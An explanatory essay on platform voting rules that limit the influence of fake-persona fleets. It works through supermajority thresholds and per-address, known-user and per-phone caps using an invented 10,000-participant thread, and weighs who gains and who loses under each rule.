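Another option is to require a larger majority. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes voting rules by Shahaf and colleagues that aim to stop Sybils from changing the status quo against the will of the real voters. If a share σ of the votes is fake, a proposal needs more than (1 + σ)/2 of all votes to guarantee that most real voters support it. With 1,000 fakes among 10,000 voters, it needs more than 5,500 votes. Even if all the fakes vote in favour, more than 4,500 of those votes must then come from the 9,000 real voters.

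If all the fakes vote against, the real voters need 61 per cent support among themselves. Once a third of the votes are fake, even unanimous real voters can't pass anything, which is why Shahaf and colleagues could guarantee results only below that level. Anyone applying the rule has to estimate how many voters are fake, but doesn't have to identify them. Even that estimate is difficult for a platform, because a fleet can gather on one thread. Meta's figure of 5 per cent for Facebook as a whole wouldn't apply to a thread where half of the participants are fake.

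### A thread with 10,000 participants

Digg, X and Meta designed their rules around differences of opinion. Counting a thread's participants by network address is an inference from the peer-to-peer rules, and no platform seems to have published a test of it. An invented example can still show who would benefit from such counting and who would be harmed.

Suppose a thread has 10,000 participants, and one operator runs 1,000 of them. The platform counts at most ten voices per address, shared equally if more than ten accounts take part from it. If the operator has 20 addresses with 50 personas at each, the fleet counts as 200 voices. If the operator has 1,000 addresses, one for each persona, the fleet still counts as 1,000 voices. But 300 honest participants behind one carrier-grade NAT address count as only ten voices, so each has a thirtieth of a voice.

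Suppose ten such carrier addresses account for 3,000 of the 9,000 honest participants, and the other 6,000 connect from uncrowded addresses. The cap then reduces the honest total to 6,100. A careful operator who runs 1,000 accounts, each from its own address, loses none of them. The fleet's share of all counted participants therefore rises from 10 per cent (1,000 of 10,000) to 14 per cent (1,000 of 7,100).

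The platform can correct this by giving busy addresses a higher cap. Suppose it allows one voice for every ten people known to use an address regularly, with a minimum of ten voices. A carrier address with 3,000 regular users then gets 300 voices, so all of its honest participants count in full.

| Where the fleet connects | Fleet's share with no cap | With ten voices per address | With a cap based on known users |
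|---|---|---|---|
| 20 household addresses | 10% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 household addresses | 10% | 14.1% | 10% |
| The ten carrier addresses | 10% | 0.4% | 8.3% |

The 3,000 honest participants behind the carrier gain most, going from 100 voices to 3,000. But an operator who can get connections behind the same carrier also gains. If the operator runs 100 personas at each of the ten addresses, 400 participants at each address share 300 voices, and the fleet gets 75 of them. Across the ten addresses, the fleet has 750 voices, or 8.3 per cent of the total, compared with 0.4 per cent under the flat cap. The honest participants at those addresses lose a quarter of their voices to the fleet.

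The number of known users must also come from a source that the operator can't inflate. If the platform counted accounts, someone could log in 3,000 stored accounts from one address for a few months and give that address a cap of 300. The 575,000 accounts that Meta found in storage would be enough for 191 addresses. Cloudflare recognises carrier-grade NAT by the variety of an address's traffic, which would be harder to fake, though a social network sees less of that traffic than Cloudflare does.

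Neither cap reduces the share of a fleet with 1,000 household addresses, which now cost very little to rent. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* lists rigging internet polls from multiple IP addresses as an example of the attack, so the weakness is old. Also limiting voices by a second scarce resource, such as phones, would do more. If the 1,000 personas ran on 100 phones and the platform allowed only one voice per phone, the fleet would fall to 100 voices, or 1.1 per cent of the total if the honest participants all kept theirs. At the invented price of $60 per phone used earlier, 900 more phones would cost the operator $54,000. Honest people who share a phone would lose some influence, but there are far fewer of them than people who share an address. The platform would have to tell real phones from software that imitates them.

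### What a discount on votes can't fix

None of these rules weakens a fleet small enough to give each persona its own phone and address. If a post needs 50 independent voices to trend, 35 such personas supply 35 of them, and 15 real people can supply the rest.

Weighting likes also does nothing about what the personas write. A reader who finds forty similar comments under an article may take them for public opinion, however they are ranked. The platform could show fewer comments from sources that seem related, but that would hide some people's comments because of who shares their connection. The case for limiting related sources is stronger for trending lists and recommendations, because nobody has a right to a place in them and an author's followers can still see a post that is left out.

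Schroeder and colleagues also warn that as AI posts flood in, ranking systems may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would favour celebrities over ordinary people. A platform could make this worse if it gave more weight to well-connected accounts because they seemed more independent. Setting the same limit for every source avoids this problem, but raising the limit for carriers would make the rule less simple.

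Quietly discounting an account's votes is also harder to contest than a ban, because the person affected may never notice. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to have a process for handling false positives. A similar notice could tell people when their votes count for less. But it would also show an operator which personas the platform had linked, so a platform might do better to publish the general rule and let anyone ask for a review.
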